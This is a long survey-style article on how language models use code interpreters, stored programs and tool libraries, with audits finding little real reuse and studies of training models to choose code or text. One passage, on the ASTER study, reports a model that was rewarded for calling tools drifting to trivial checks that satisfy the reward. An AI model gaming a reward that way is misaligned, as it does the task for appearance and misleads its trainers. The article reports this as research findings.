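Dynamic Cheatsheet would be in a similar position if it kept its memory but lost its interpreter. The stored solver would still be in the prompt, but the model would have to carry it out in text. The result might not be as bad, because the Game of 24 is small and a description of a good method could help a model that works by hand. The withdrawal test also used a depth at which these models were already near chance without code, so it can show only that the program didn't improve their accuracy. The study did not withdraw the interpreter from Sol or Opus.

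An interpreter can also help a model correct its program. At depth 127, the 30-billion-parameter model often needed to run its code only once, while the 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running the program, reading the result and fixing the code. Tong and colleagues ran each program only once, so their comparison leaves out this benefit.

Running code also doesn't have to use more tokens. At depth 31, the 30-billion-parameter model often used fewer tokens with code than without, because a short program replaced a long calculation, and the 4-billion-parameter model used at most about 35% more.

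### What is possible in principle

These experiments show what particular models did. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove more generally that a model with a tool can do things a text-only model can't. Of their two arguments, the one about length is much more relevant to stored solvers.

Their argument about what a model can produce at all starts from its support, the set of texts that it could generate with a probability above zero. Since a model gives almost any text some tiny probability, they count only texts with a probability of at least ε, a small threshold. They then imagine a random oracle, a black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and repeats the string if the same input comes back. A model with access to the box can look up the string. A model without it has to guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p(y)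 is the probability that the model with the tool writes a solution y containing the string, the text-only model writes the same solution with probability

q(y) = p(y) × 2⁻ᵐ

If the string y is long enough, we can choose a threshold ε that is below p(y), the probability that the model with the tool produces y, and above q(y), the probability that the model without it does. The model with the tool can also ignore the tool, so it can still produce everything the other model can. Its support, meaning the set of outputs with probability above ε, is therefore strictly larger.

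The proof works only because nobody can compute a random oracle by hand. Lin and Xu describe a random oracle as an idealised version of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which scramble data into a fixed-length string, but a patient person can compute SHA-256 on paper. The theorem covers tools that supply information the model has no other way to get, such as a search engine. A Game of 24 solver supplies no such information, because everything it prints follows from the four numbers and the rules.

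The argument about length concerns token efficiency. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and the same loop takes millions of tokens to carry out in text. Lin and Xu fix a budget B, which covers the prompt, the model's output and everything that goes in and out of the tool. They call a strategy feasible if the model has some chance of carrying it out within B. For any budget, one can pick a problem so large that the written-out version no longer fits while the program still does. (Their theorem is worded as if one problem size would do for every budget, but the proof gives a size for each budget.)

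This is a good description of what happens on the circuit task at large depths, but it has limits:

- The program has to stay short as the problem grows, and so does its input. Lin and Xu count solving a 1,000 × 1,000 system of equations as a few tokens, which is true only if the million numbers are already in a file.
- It compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. A text-only model may still solve the problem with a cleverer one, as when a player of the Game of 24 works backwards from 24.
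- "Some chance" can be tiny. The theorem doesn't tell us how often a model will think of the program or write it correctly.

In the Game of 24, a brute-force search written out as text may or may not fit within the token limit, depending on the puzzle and on how tersely the model writes. Lin and Xu let their models write up to 16,384 tokens, enough for about 240 to 910 expressions by the earlier rough estimate. The program needed 531 expressions to solve 7, 7, 8, 11.

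The length of the written-out version also matters. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can imitate t steps of a simple computer using t × O(w²) tokens, where w is the number of bits in each of the computer's numbers. Without multiplication and division, it takes t × O(w) tokens. For a fixed w, then, the text grows only in proportion to the running time. However, the proof uses weights set by hand and doesn't show that trained models can do this.

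Lin and Xu's experiment supports the practical side of their case. They compared two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 512 hard competition problems, one that they had trained to use Python and one that works only in text. With one attempt per problem, the Python version scored 51% and the text version 36%. With 256 attempts, they scored 82% and 68%, so repeated attempts in text didn't close the gap. The Python version solved 15.4% of the problems that the text version never solved, and failed on 1.8% that the text version did solve. That 1.8% would be zero if a model with a tool kept every ability it had without one, as the theory assumes, but neither training nor a limited number of attempts guarantees this.

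### Reliable steps without an interpreter

If the interpreter helps mainly by executing code reliably, another reliable way to execute it should work as well, such as a model that executes code itself. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), a transformer learned to run MicroPy, a small language similar to Python, from records of running programs, and predicted the execution steps with 100% accuracy. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes CWM, a model also trained on such records, which reliably predicts line by line what ordinary Python programs will do. According to *Loom* (2026), Tzamos built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run, directly into the weights of a seven-layer transformer.

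One comparison in the MicroPy study goes against the usual pattern. A leading general-purpose model received MicroPy's full documentation, then wrote and ran its own simulator in Python. The simulator's output matched the correct record in only 73% to 78% of cases because it implemented some of the language's rules incorrectly.

Another option is to keep an ordinary model and check every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle also involved in a dispute over whether models reason. The player has three pegs and must move a stack of discs from one to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

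They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, and made a separate call for every move. Each call contained only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, so that errors earlier in the history couldn't affect later answers. The model returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

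If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins a vote with a margin of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, about the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues report for the model's shorter answers, the chance of a million correct moves without voting is around 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Requiring a winning margin of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a margin of three raises it to 99.9%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

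The system made every move correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. So a language model can carry out a very long procedure without error and without writing or running code of its own.

But this is quite different from working by hand. An ordinary program outside the model passed each position to the next call, counted the votes and discarded the bad answers. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. The run needed more than three million model calls to produce a list of moves that a few lines of Python can generate. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to find out how far a model could go step by step.

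The method also depends on errors being scattered. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two equal groups of pieces along a row by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves. Most are easy, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time, and voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance and the wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three lowers that chance to 23%. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

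Pushkin and Abbé partly fixed this by giving the model more context. When the model's first answers disagree, their system has it write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes the vote from those longer attempts. This raised o4-mini's score with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining several models could also help.

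## When do models reuse the code they store?

An interpreter can run a stored program reliably, but the program only helps if the model reuses it. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o reused one solver on nearly every puzzle. Some other systems that store code or proofs reused almost nothing, although their developers attributed the gains to reuse. Reuse seems to depend on how similar the problems are, how badly the model does without the stored code, and who decides when to use it.

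### One tool for every question of a kind

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a Python function, or tool, for each of six tasks, and had the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo use it. In one task, logical deduction, the model has to work out the order of five objects in a row from a description of them.

GPT-4 starts with three solved examples and proposes one function that should solve all of them. For logical deduction, it wrote a brute-force search through the possible orders. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again, up to three times.

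It then tests the function on three more examples by turning each question into a function call. When a test fails, GPT-4 can rewrite the call but not the function. GPT-4 used error messages to correct a mistake only twice in 60 trials.

The last step, wrapping, combines the code and the successful calls into one prompt for GPT-3.5. The model then only has to turn each new question into a call. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 240 new questions per task.

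| Task | Method in the tool | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, tool | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | search | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | simulation | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Closing open brackets | stack | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Sorting words | sort | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | search or Euclid's algorithm | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
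| Scheduling a meeting | overlap of free times | 18.9 | 100 | 55.6 | 100 |

This setup ensures that the model always reuses the tool, which is in every prompt and fits every question. The model still has to translate each question into a call to the tool. The logical deduction tool tries all 120 orders and can't miss the right one, so the remaining errors on that task probably come mostly from translation. On the bracket task, GPT-4 sometimes closed a few brackets itself before calling the function, and it scored lower than GPT-3.5. With the same tools, the much weaker model ada solved 66% of the remainder problems but only 3% of the logical deductions.

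Reusing written reasoning didn't work nearly as well as reusing a tool. When GPT-3.5 received GPT-4's chains of thought as examples instead, it scored 36.8% on logical deduction and 63.2% on tracking.

Making the tool was harder than using it. GPT-4 made a working tool in three of five trials each on logical deduction and scheduling, and in four of five on tracking. GPT-3.5 failed all fifteen trials on those tasks, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

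### Picking a stored tool

Questions of different kinds usually arrive mixed together, so Cai and colleagues added a dispatcher, a third model that reads each question and picks a stored tool. If no tool fits, a stronger model or a person answers. The system saves these questions until it has enough of one kind to make a new tool.

They call this a functional cache. It stores the method for solving a problem, so it still works when the numbers change, whereas an ordinary cache stores answers and returns one when a similarly worded question comes in.

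With GPT-3.5 as the dispatcher, the system picked the right tool 95% of the time on a mixture of the six tasks. In a separate test that included unfamiliar tasks, it correctly judged whether a new tool was needed 96% of the time. But tasks such as sorting words and scheduling a meeting are easy to tell apart, so these figures may not carry over to tasks that resemble each other.

### How many uses pay for a tool?

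Let M be the cost of making a tool, D the cost of solving one problem directly, and T the cost of solving it with the tool. Solving n problems costs nD without the tool and M + nT with it. These are equal when

n = M / (D − T)

Cai and colleagues report that a GPT-4 call costs more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 call. Suppose a GPT-3.5 call costs 1 unit, a GPT-4 call costs 15, and making the tool takes ten GPT-4 calls, including retries. Then M = 150, D = 15 and T = 1, so n = 150 / 14 ≈ 10.7, and the tool lowers the total cost once it has been used on eleven problems. For 240 problems, the total is 390 units with the tool and 3,600 without it.

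Nearly all of this saving comes from replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 would have answered the questions anyway, D is also about 1, and the tool improves accuracy but never recovers its cost. The formula also assumes equally good answers, but on logical deduction GPT-3.5 with the tool scored nine points lower than GPT-4 without it.

A mixed stream of problems changes the calculation. Suppose that a stored tool fits only a fraction f of the problems, and that looking for one costs L each time. The expected saving per problem is then f(D − T) − L, so

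n = M / (f(D − T) − L)

With the same prices and one GPT-3.5 call for the dispatcher (L = 1), the number of problems needed to recover the cost of one tool grows quickly as f falls:

| Share of problems the tool fits | Problems needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 10% | 375 |
| 7% or less | never |

A library with many tools also has to recover the cost of making all of them, including the ones that no model ever uses.

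### Libraries with almost no reuse

LEGO-Prover proves competition theorems in Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. Its prover writes proofs using a library of lemmas, which are smaller proved statements, and its evolver adds new lemmas and reworks old ones. The system accumulated over 20,000 lemmas, which its developers described as reusable skills.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched the released logs for reuse. In the attempts that solved a problem, the prover's prompts included 1,233 lemmas. Only one of these appeared word for word in two solutions, which counts as one direct reuse. They also searched by name alone, to catch lemmas the prover had edited, and found six lemmas reused once and none reused more often.

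The released logs contain only the final successful attempts, so reuse could still have happened inside the evolver. A lemma could also help as an example to imitate. To test for such benefits, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass between problems. On 12 problems with 50 attempts each, this version solved only one fewer than the original. The test is small, and a library can't grow much over 12 problems.

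They suggest that self-correction better explains the gains. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, LEGO-Prover saves it as a request, and the evolver tries to prove it again. The model therefore gets extra attempts at the difficult steps of a problem, which would help even if no lemma were ever reused in another problem.

TroVE, another library system, writes Python programs for competition-style questions from the MATH collection. For each question, the model writes five programs without the library, five that each create a new function, and five that use a stored function. The system runs all fifteen and takes the most common answer.

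TroVE's developers hadn't released their logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again. After 3,201 questions, its libraries held 15 functions. Correct solutions reused a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. If f is about 3 in 3,201, or 0.1%, it is far below the 7% that the dispatcher example needs to break even.

They then removed the programs that use the library and had the model write more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at fifteen. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library contained only import statements, which load standard packages.

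TroVE's gains more likely come from repeated sampling, since a vote among fifteen programs tends to be more accurate than a single program.

### The same comparison at equal cost

In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% on MATH and a baseline without a library scored 12%. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) let the baseline write fifteen programs per question, as TroVE does. The baseline then scored 24%, and their run of TroVE scored 22%.

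They also found a fault in TroVE's voting. The published description has all fifteen programs vote together, but the code picked a winner from each group of five and then chose among the three winners. Correcting this raised TroVE to 25%, leaving a one-point lead that wasn't statistically significant. If a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever one of the fifteen programs found it, the two systems would score 44% and 43%.

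Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, made a similar comparison for LEGO-Prover. Their baseline has the model translate a written proof directly into Isabelle. One LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as a baseline attempt with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and about fourteen times as much with o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved.

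| Model and share of the test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

At equal cost, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappears with both stronger models. The o3-mini result covers only about 24 theorems, so its exact size means little.

The models could use a lemma when given one, but the logs again showed no direct reuse. Of GPT-4o-mini's 189 successful proofs, 13 contained a supplied lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different theorems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also looked for looser copying by counting how many words of a lemma would have to change to match part of a proof. Lemmas that the prover had seen were no more likely to resemble parts of two proofs than lemmas it hadn't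 seen. The system seems to write lemmas that are too specific to help prove other theorems.

Ian Berlot-Attwell co-wrote all three audits, so they aren't fully independent. But they mention another system, DynaSaur, whose developers also reported high scores with low reuse. The audits also used older models, and a stronger model might write more general functions or recognise more chances to use them.

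### Newer models and their libraries

Newer models are better at using libraries but still leave much of the available code unused. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test called LibraryUseBench, in which eight models write programs with established, human-written libraries. More capable models used the libraries more.

Yet given a short prompt to use the library and write little code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of its runs. It also never encountered 36% of the library functions and other named parts that the reference solutions use. A more detailed prompt, with instructions to read the documentation and keep Luna's own code thin, reduced the 36% to 5%. Luna searches a library for names it expects, so it misses unfamiliar functions.

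The libraries also did not make the programs more correct. Three inexpensive models passed an average of 85.4% of tests with the human-written libraries and 86.4% with none. The libraries made the programs shorter but raised the cost per problem from about $0.10 to $0.24. On these figures, D − T is negative and a library would never pay for itself in model costs, however often it was used, although shorter programs may save work later. The benchmark includes only problems that a model can solve without a library, which limits how much a library could improve correctness.

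Reuse can also decline over time. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) follows agents (models that work through a task in many steps with tools) as they extend their own code over several turns. Reuse of the functions they wrote earlier fell by 8 to 24 percentage points between the second turn and the last, even though the instructions kept listing those functions. The agents had looked at the functions, so a failure to find them doesn't explain the decline.

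Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested whether more reuse would help on simulated office work, such as moving data between applications and analysing documents. They gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a command line, with or without a permanent folder for tools the models made. In the prompts, they encouraged the models to add tools to the folder and use them.

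| Benchmark and model | Tools made | Used again in a later task | Score without folder (%) | Score with folder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 | 48.5 | 46.9 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

The models called a self-made tool in about 60% of all tasks, far more often than the audits found in LEGO-Prover or TroVE. But Mak and colleagues detected no gain in score. In APEX-Agents, tasks that used a self-made tool typically took about 31,000 more tokens than the same tasks without the folder. GPT-5.5's stored tools also failed more often than commands it wrote on the spot. These models can write a short command whenever they need one, so a stored copy saves them little.

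A high reuse rate is weak evidence that a library works. *LAGO* (2026) describes a system that takes 79% to 86% of its routines from a library, and notes that this rate measures how often the system retrieves routines, not whether they help.

Some models gain from a library when they can choose well from it. In *TimeSage-MT*, Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) offered two models 226 code templates for analysing data that changes over time, such as prices or energy use. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 39 to 45 points out of 100, but the weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, rose only from 37 to 38. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the weaker model, GPT-3.5, gained more than the stronger one. The difference may be that GPT-3.5 had the right tool in its prompt, while Qwen had to find it among hundreds.

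### Instructions to read instead of code to run

A library can also store procedures as text. *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeSkillBank, a collection of 1,006,822 "skills" drawn from 19,769 public code repositories. Each skill describes when a procedure applies, what its steps are and how it can fail. In the main test, the model writes a draft, reviews it with access to a few retrieved skills, and then revises it. The control has the same review step but no skills.

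Skills raised the score in 57 of 72 comparisons, left it unchanged in six and lowered it in nine. The comparisons covered nine model settings and eight benchmarks, and the average score rose from 42.9 to 47.9. Scores on repairing real software rose in all nine comparisons, but scores on short programming problems fell in three, including a drop from 52.2 to 45.3 for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode.

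This is good evidence that stored procedures can help on varied tasks, but the procedures came from software that people had maintained and tested, and the model read them as advice. Tong, Wang and colleagues also compared CodeSkillBank with three banks that a model had built from agents' attempts at practice tasks. On seven of the benchmarks, DeepSeek's DS4-Flash averaged 49.5 with CodeSkillBank, about 41.6 without any skills, and 27.9 to 32.8 with the other banks. The banks built from experience therefore seem to have lowered its scores.

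In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) had more success using a model's own experience. Their system, ARISE, finds steps that recur in a model's successful attempts, such as checking a suspect's alibi, and writes an instruction for each, which they call an agent subroutine. When such a step comes up again, a separate call to the same model carries out the instruction.

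They then rewrote the same procedures as Python tools and compared them with the original subroutines on five tasks: three based on stories, one on basketball contract rules, and one on planning meetings. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 67.4% with subroutines and 48.3% with the Python tools, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 77.7% and 69.8%. The Python tools did worse in nine of the ten combinations of model and task.

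A short program can't judge whether a motive is convincing, so the tools' poor results on murder mysteries are unsurprising. But they also did worse on meeting planning, scoring 18% against 51% with DeepSeek-V3, even though fitting meetings and travel times into a day is a search problem that should suit a program. Cai and colleagues' scheduling tool was right every time on a simpler version without travel. GPT-4 had also made that tool from solved examples and tested it on others, whereas Lei and colleagues made theirs by converting written steps meant for a model to interpret.

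### Does a shared structure explain the difference?

A natural explanation is that reuse helps when all the problems have exactly the same structure, and helps less as they vary more. One search procedure solves every Game of 24 puzzle, and one of GPT-4's tools fits every question in its task. MATH questions have much less in common. After reading them, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that they are too diverse for a library of functions, and that standard Python packages already cover the parts they share.

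Visual puzzles offer good support for this explanation. In *VisualCoding*, Liu, Jin and Li (2026) sorted 2,960 test questions about images into 69 families, such as mazes, jigsaws and mirrored patterns. For each family, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to write a solver, tested it on training images with known answers, and revised it. The researchers then froze the best program.

Each program has a scope rule that uses measurements from the program to determine whether its answer is likely to be reliable. For example, the rule may reject an answer if the match between puzzle pieces is weak. When the rule rejects an answer, an ordinary agent handles the question. Families without a good enough program use text advice if any is available.

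With this method, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average over four benchmarks rose from 66.8% to 76.1%. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 43.4% to 68.6% using programs that Pro had written. In one benchmark, the agent had failed 194 questions on all four attempts. The programs were used for 88 of these and got 81 right, which is hard to explain by repeated sampling alone.

The same study shows how much accuracy can depend on who decides to use a program. Liu and colleagues delivered identical programs in different ways on two of the benchmarks:

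| How Gemini 3.1 Pro received the program | TIR-Bench (%) | MIRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No program, ordinary tools | 62.9 | 37.2 |
| As a written procedure | 69.4 | 44.4 |
| As code it could call | 73.2 | 44.9 |
| As a result to use in its answer | 75.5 | 45.5 |
| Program's answer returned directly | 76.3 | 47.1 |

On both benchmarks, accuracy was higher when the model had fewer decisions to make. Even when the model received the finished result, it sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The system was also given each question's family in advance, so it never had to identify the type of problem.

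In robotics, where tasks overlap but are not identical, reuse falls between these extremes. *ReSkill* (2026) compares functions across programs that control a robot arm. Of 611 functions written for ten tasks, 19% were identical to a function in another task. In four tasks added later, the share was 39%. Reuse occurred mainly within families of related tasks, while programs that had started separately tended to contain functions with the same names but rewritten code.

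*SEAR* (2026), also a study of robots that build up a library, found that the most used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses and that most of the library went unused. The skills that carried over to a different simulator were mostly general ones, such as ways to grasp an object. The library also hurt one model's performance at first. Kimi K3 scored 26 points lower with it than without it in the first seven steps of the curriculum, but at least 24 points higher from step 28 on.

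The benefit of storing code depends on what the model can do without it, as well as on how similar the problems are. The equation puzzles that GPT-4o solved in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* were all alike, yet about three quarters of its gain came before it had stored anything. The office agents reused their tools often and gained nothing. In both cases, the models could already write most of the code they needed from scratch. A stored program helps most when the model would otherwise fail or use many more resources to reach an answer, as GPT-4o did on the Game of 24 when it kept calculating by hand.

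Most of the evidence for the role of structure also comes from comparing different systems on different tasks. A better test would keep the model and the library system fixed and vary only how much the problems have in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues proposed a suitable dataset of artificial problems built from a known library of functions. Researchers would know which functions each problem shares with the others and could check whether a model finds and reuses them.

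## How does access to code change the way a model reasons?

Many models with access to a code interpreter still work through problems in text instead of running code. Training makes models better at choosing when to run code, although some learn to use it only to check an answer they already have. Models that rely on code get more answers right, but their written solutions more often lack steps that a proof would need. It is much less clear whether they also reason worse.

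### Text or code

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a code interpreter for the Game of 24 but still did the calculations in text. Stronger models may be especially prone to this. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes experiments on mathematical problems in which weaker models such as GPT-3.5 used the interpreter more readily and scored higher because of it. Perhaps stronger models try to solve more problems in text because they more often can. Requiring models to always write code wouldn't work either, since text sometimes gives better results even on tasks that a program could solve, according to *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024).

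Choosing between code and text reasoning is hard because a question rarely indicates which method suits it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *R1-Code-Interpreter* that the better method depends on the type of task, its complexity and the model's own abilities. Models also write scripts that just contain an answer already reached in text, so running them adds nothing.

Merely offering a model a tool can do harm. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on hard competition problems, with and without access to Python. The "Thinking" models write a long chain of thought before answering.

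| Model | Correct, no Python (%) | Correct, Python offered (%) | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

The larger Thinking model lost eight points while making almost no tool calls, so bad code can't be the cause. The change in the prompt seems to have disrupted its reasoning. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports a similar effect on ordinary questions. When offered an unneeded tool, some models failed to give answers they could give without it, even if they never called it, while other models were unaffected. Comparing results with and without tools therefore measures the effect of offering a tool as well as the effect of running code.

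### Training the choice

Chen, Liu and colleagues trained models to choose for themselves. They used 107 reasoning and planning tasks for training and held out 37 for testing. The table shows the test scores of their largest model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on the three collections the tasks came from.

| Stage | SymBench (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | Reasoning Gym (%) | All 37 tasks (%) |
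|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 22.3 | 80.4 | 39.6 | 44.1 |
| Interpreter, no training | 33.7 | 70.4 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 56.0 | 77.3 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 86.5 | 70.1 | 72.4 |

Before training, the model used code both where it helped and where it hurt. Access to the interpreter raised its score by 11 points on one collection and lowered it by 10 on another, so the average barely changed.

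In the first stage of training, the model imitated about 6,500 solutions by GPT-4o that mixed text and code and reached the right answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. When the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. This happened so often on a mixture of 107 tasks that reinforcement learning at first added only 3.5 points.

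To fix this, Chen, Liu and colleagues had the model answer every training question 20 times in advance. With p as the share of right answers, they gave each question a score of

4p(1 − p)

A question's score is 1 when the model succeeds on it half the time, 0.36 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always or never does. Training started with the high-scoring questions and added the others in stages, which brought the model to 72.4%. GPT-4o, whose solutions the model had imitated, reached 58.6% in text and 70.9% with OpenAI's interpreter.

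In one task, the trained model had to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Its first search program hit the 60-second limit, so it wrote another that tried promising positions first. The second program found a list of moves, and the model wrote a third to check them. Such checks became much more common during reinforcement learning, although the model wasn't rewarded specifically for them.

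The rise from 44.1% to 72.4% therefore reflects both better choices and better programming and debugging. As a control, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model on the same number of solutions written only in text or only as code. Both versions improved less, so being able to combine text and code seems to help.

Models learn the choice more easily when they train on a single kind of puzzle. The average gain from reinforcement learning was 27.4 points with one training task and 3.3 points with all 107, and a run on the Game of 24 alone showed clear improvement. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. Tool calls increased from less than one per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose. Most of the improvement came on puzzles that the model solved in nearly every attempt after training, which suggests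 that training reinforced solutions it could already produce.

### Code as confirmation

Some models call the interpreter only after they have settled on an answer. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this confirmatory tool usage and found it in most of the models they tested. It also takes extra computation, because a tool call interrupts the model, and the server may discard its record of the text so far and have to process all of it again. A long calculation at the start then adds to the processing needed at every later step.

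A late check is also unreliable if it repeats the original mistake. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-Thinking had to count arrangements that differ by more than a rotation or reflection. The standard method, Burnside's lemma, averages the number of arrangements that each symmetry leaves unchanged, and the result must be a whole number. The model calculated 2420 / 32 = 75.625, so it should have noticed an error. Instead, it made its only call to Python with the same faulty counts. The code rounded the result down, and the model answered 75. After training, a version of the model that ran code throughout the solution got the right answer, 88.

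Models can also ignore a correct result from their own code. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model's reasoning gave 18, its code returned the correct 17, and it answered 18. For each of the four models they examined, on each of the four sets of problems, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) calls this "code result distrust" and tries to correct it by inserting a hint that Python's arithmetic needs no rechecking.

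Ordinary rewards don't reliably prevent late checking. In *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for every right answer drifted towards using almost no code. When the reward also required a tool call, the model called the tool more often at first but later used it for trivial checks. Changing the examples it imitated before reinforcement learning helped. The best results came from 4,000 solutions with at least nine tool calls each, and the worst from 22,000 solutions with at most one. The final model scored 85.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 72.7% for the original model using text alone.

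Checking can still be useful. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, found that, compared with weaker models, those that do well with an interpreter more often check intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backwards from the goal. Adding examples of these habits to the training data improved two of three models. A model can still change course after a check during the work, but a check at the end mostly helps only if the model then starts again.

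With enough training, a model may reorganise its solutions around code. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that typically writes a short outline of the whole solution and then a program. Its solutions were shorter than long chains of thought, and it averaged 52.4% on five sets of mathematical problems, compared with 39.3% for the best comparable model without code. The gains were smallest in geometry. When a program crashed, the error sometimes led the model to revise its reasoning and reach the right answer. Programs that ran but contained a logical mistake tended to lead to wrong answers.

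### Right answers with missing steps

A task may need only a short outline followed by a program, but a mathematical problem can also require an argument. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) examined what happens to that argument when a model can run code. They use the term "tool-induced myopia" for solutions that replace the necessary reasoning with computed results, even though the code is correct. The term doesn't cover using code for a calculation within a complete argument.

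They built a benchmark called PyMath from competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python to be useful but not sufficient. Of its 1,679 problems, they used 1,000 to test seven models with and without an interpreter. They took four measurements:

- Accuracy is the share of right final answers.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- The win rate comes from GPT-5, which saw both solutions in random order, scored each for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic, and picked the better one.
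- The step score comes from a smaller model trained to recognise correct steps.

The last three measurements include only solutions with a correct final answer. In the table, each arrow goes from the score without code to the score with code.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Steps missed (%) | Step score (%) | Judge preferred code version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
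| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
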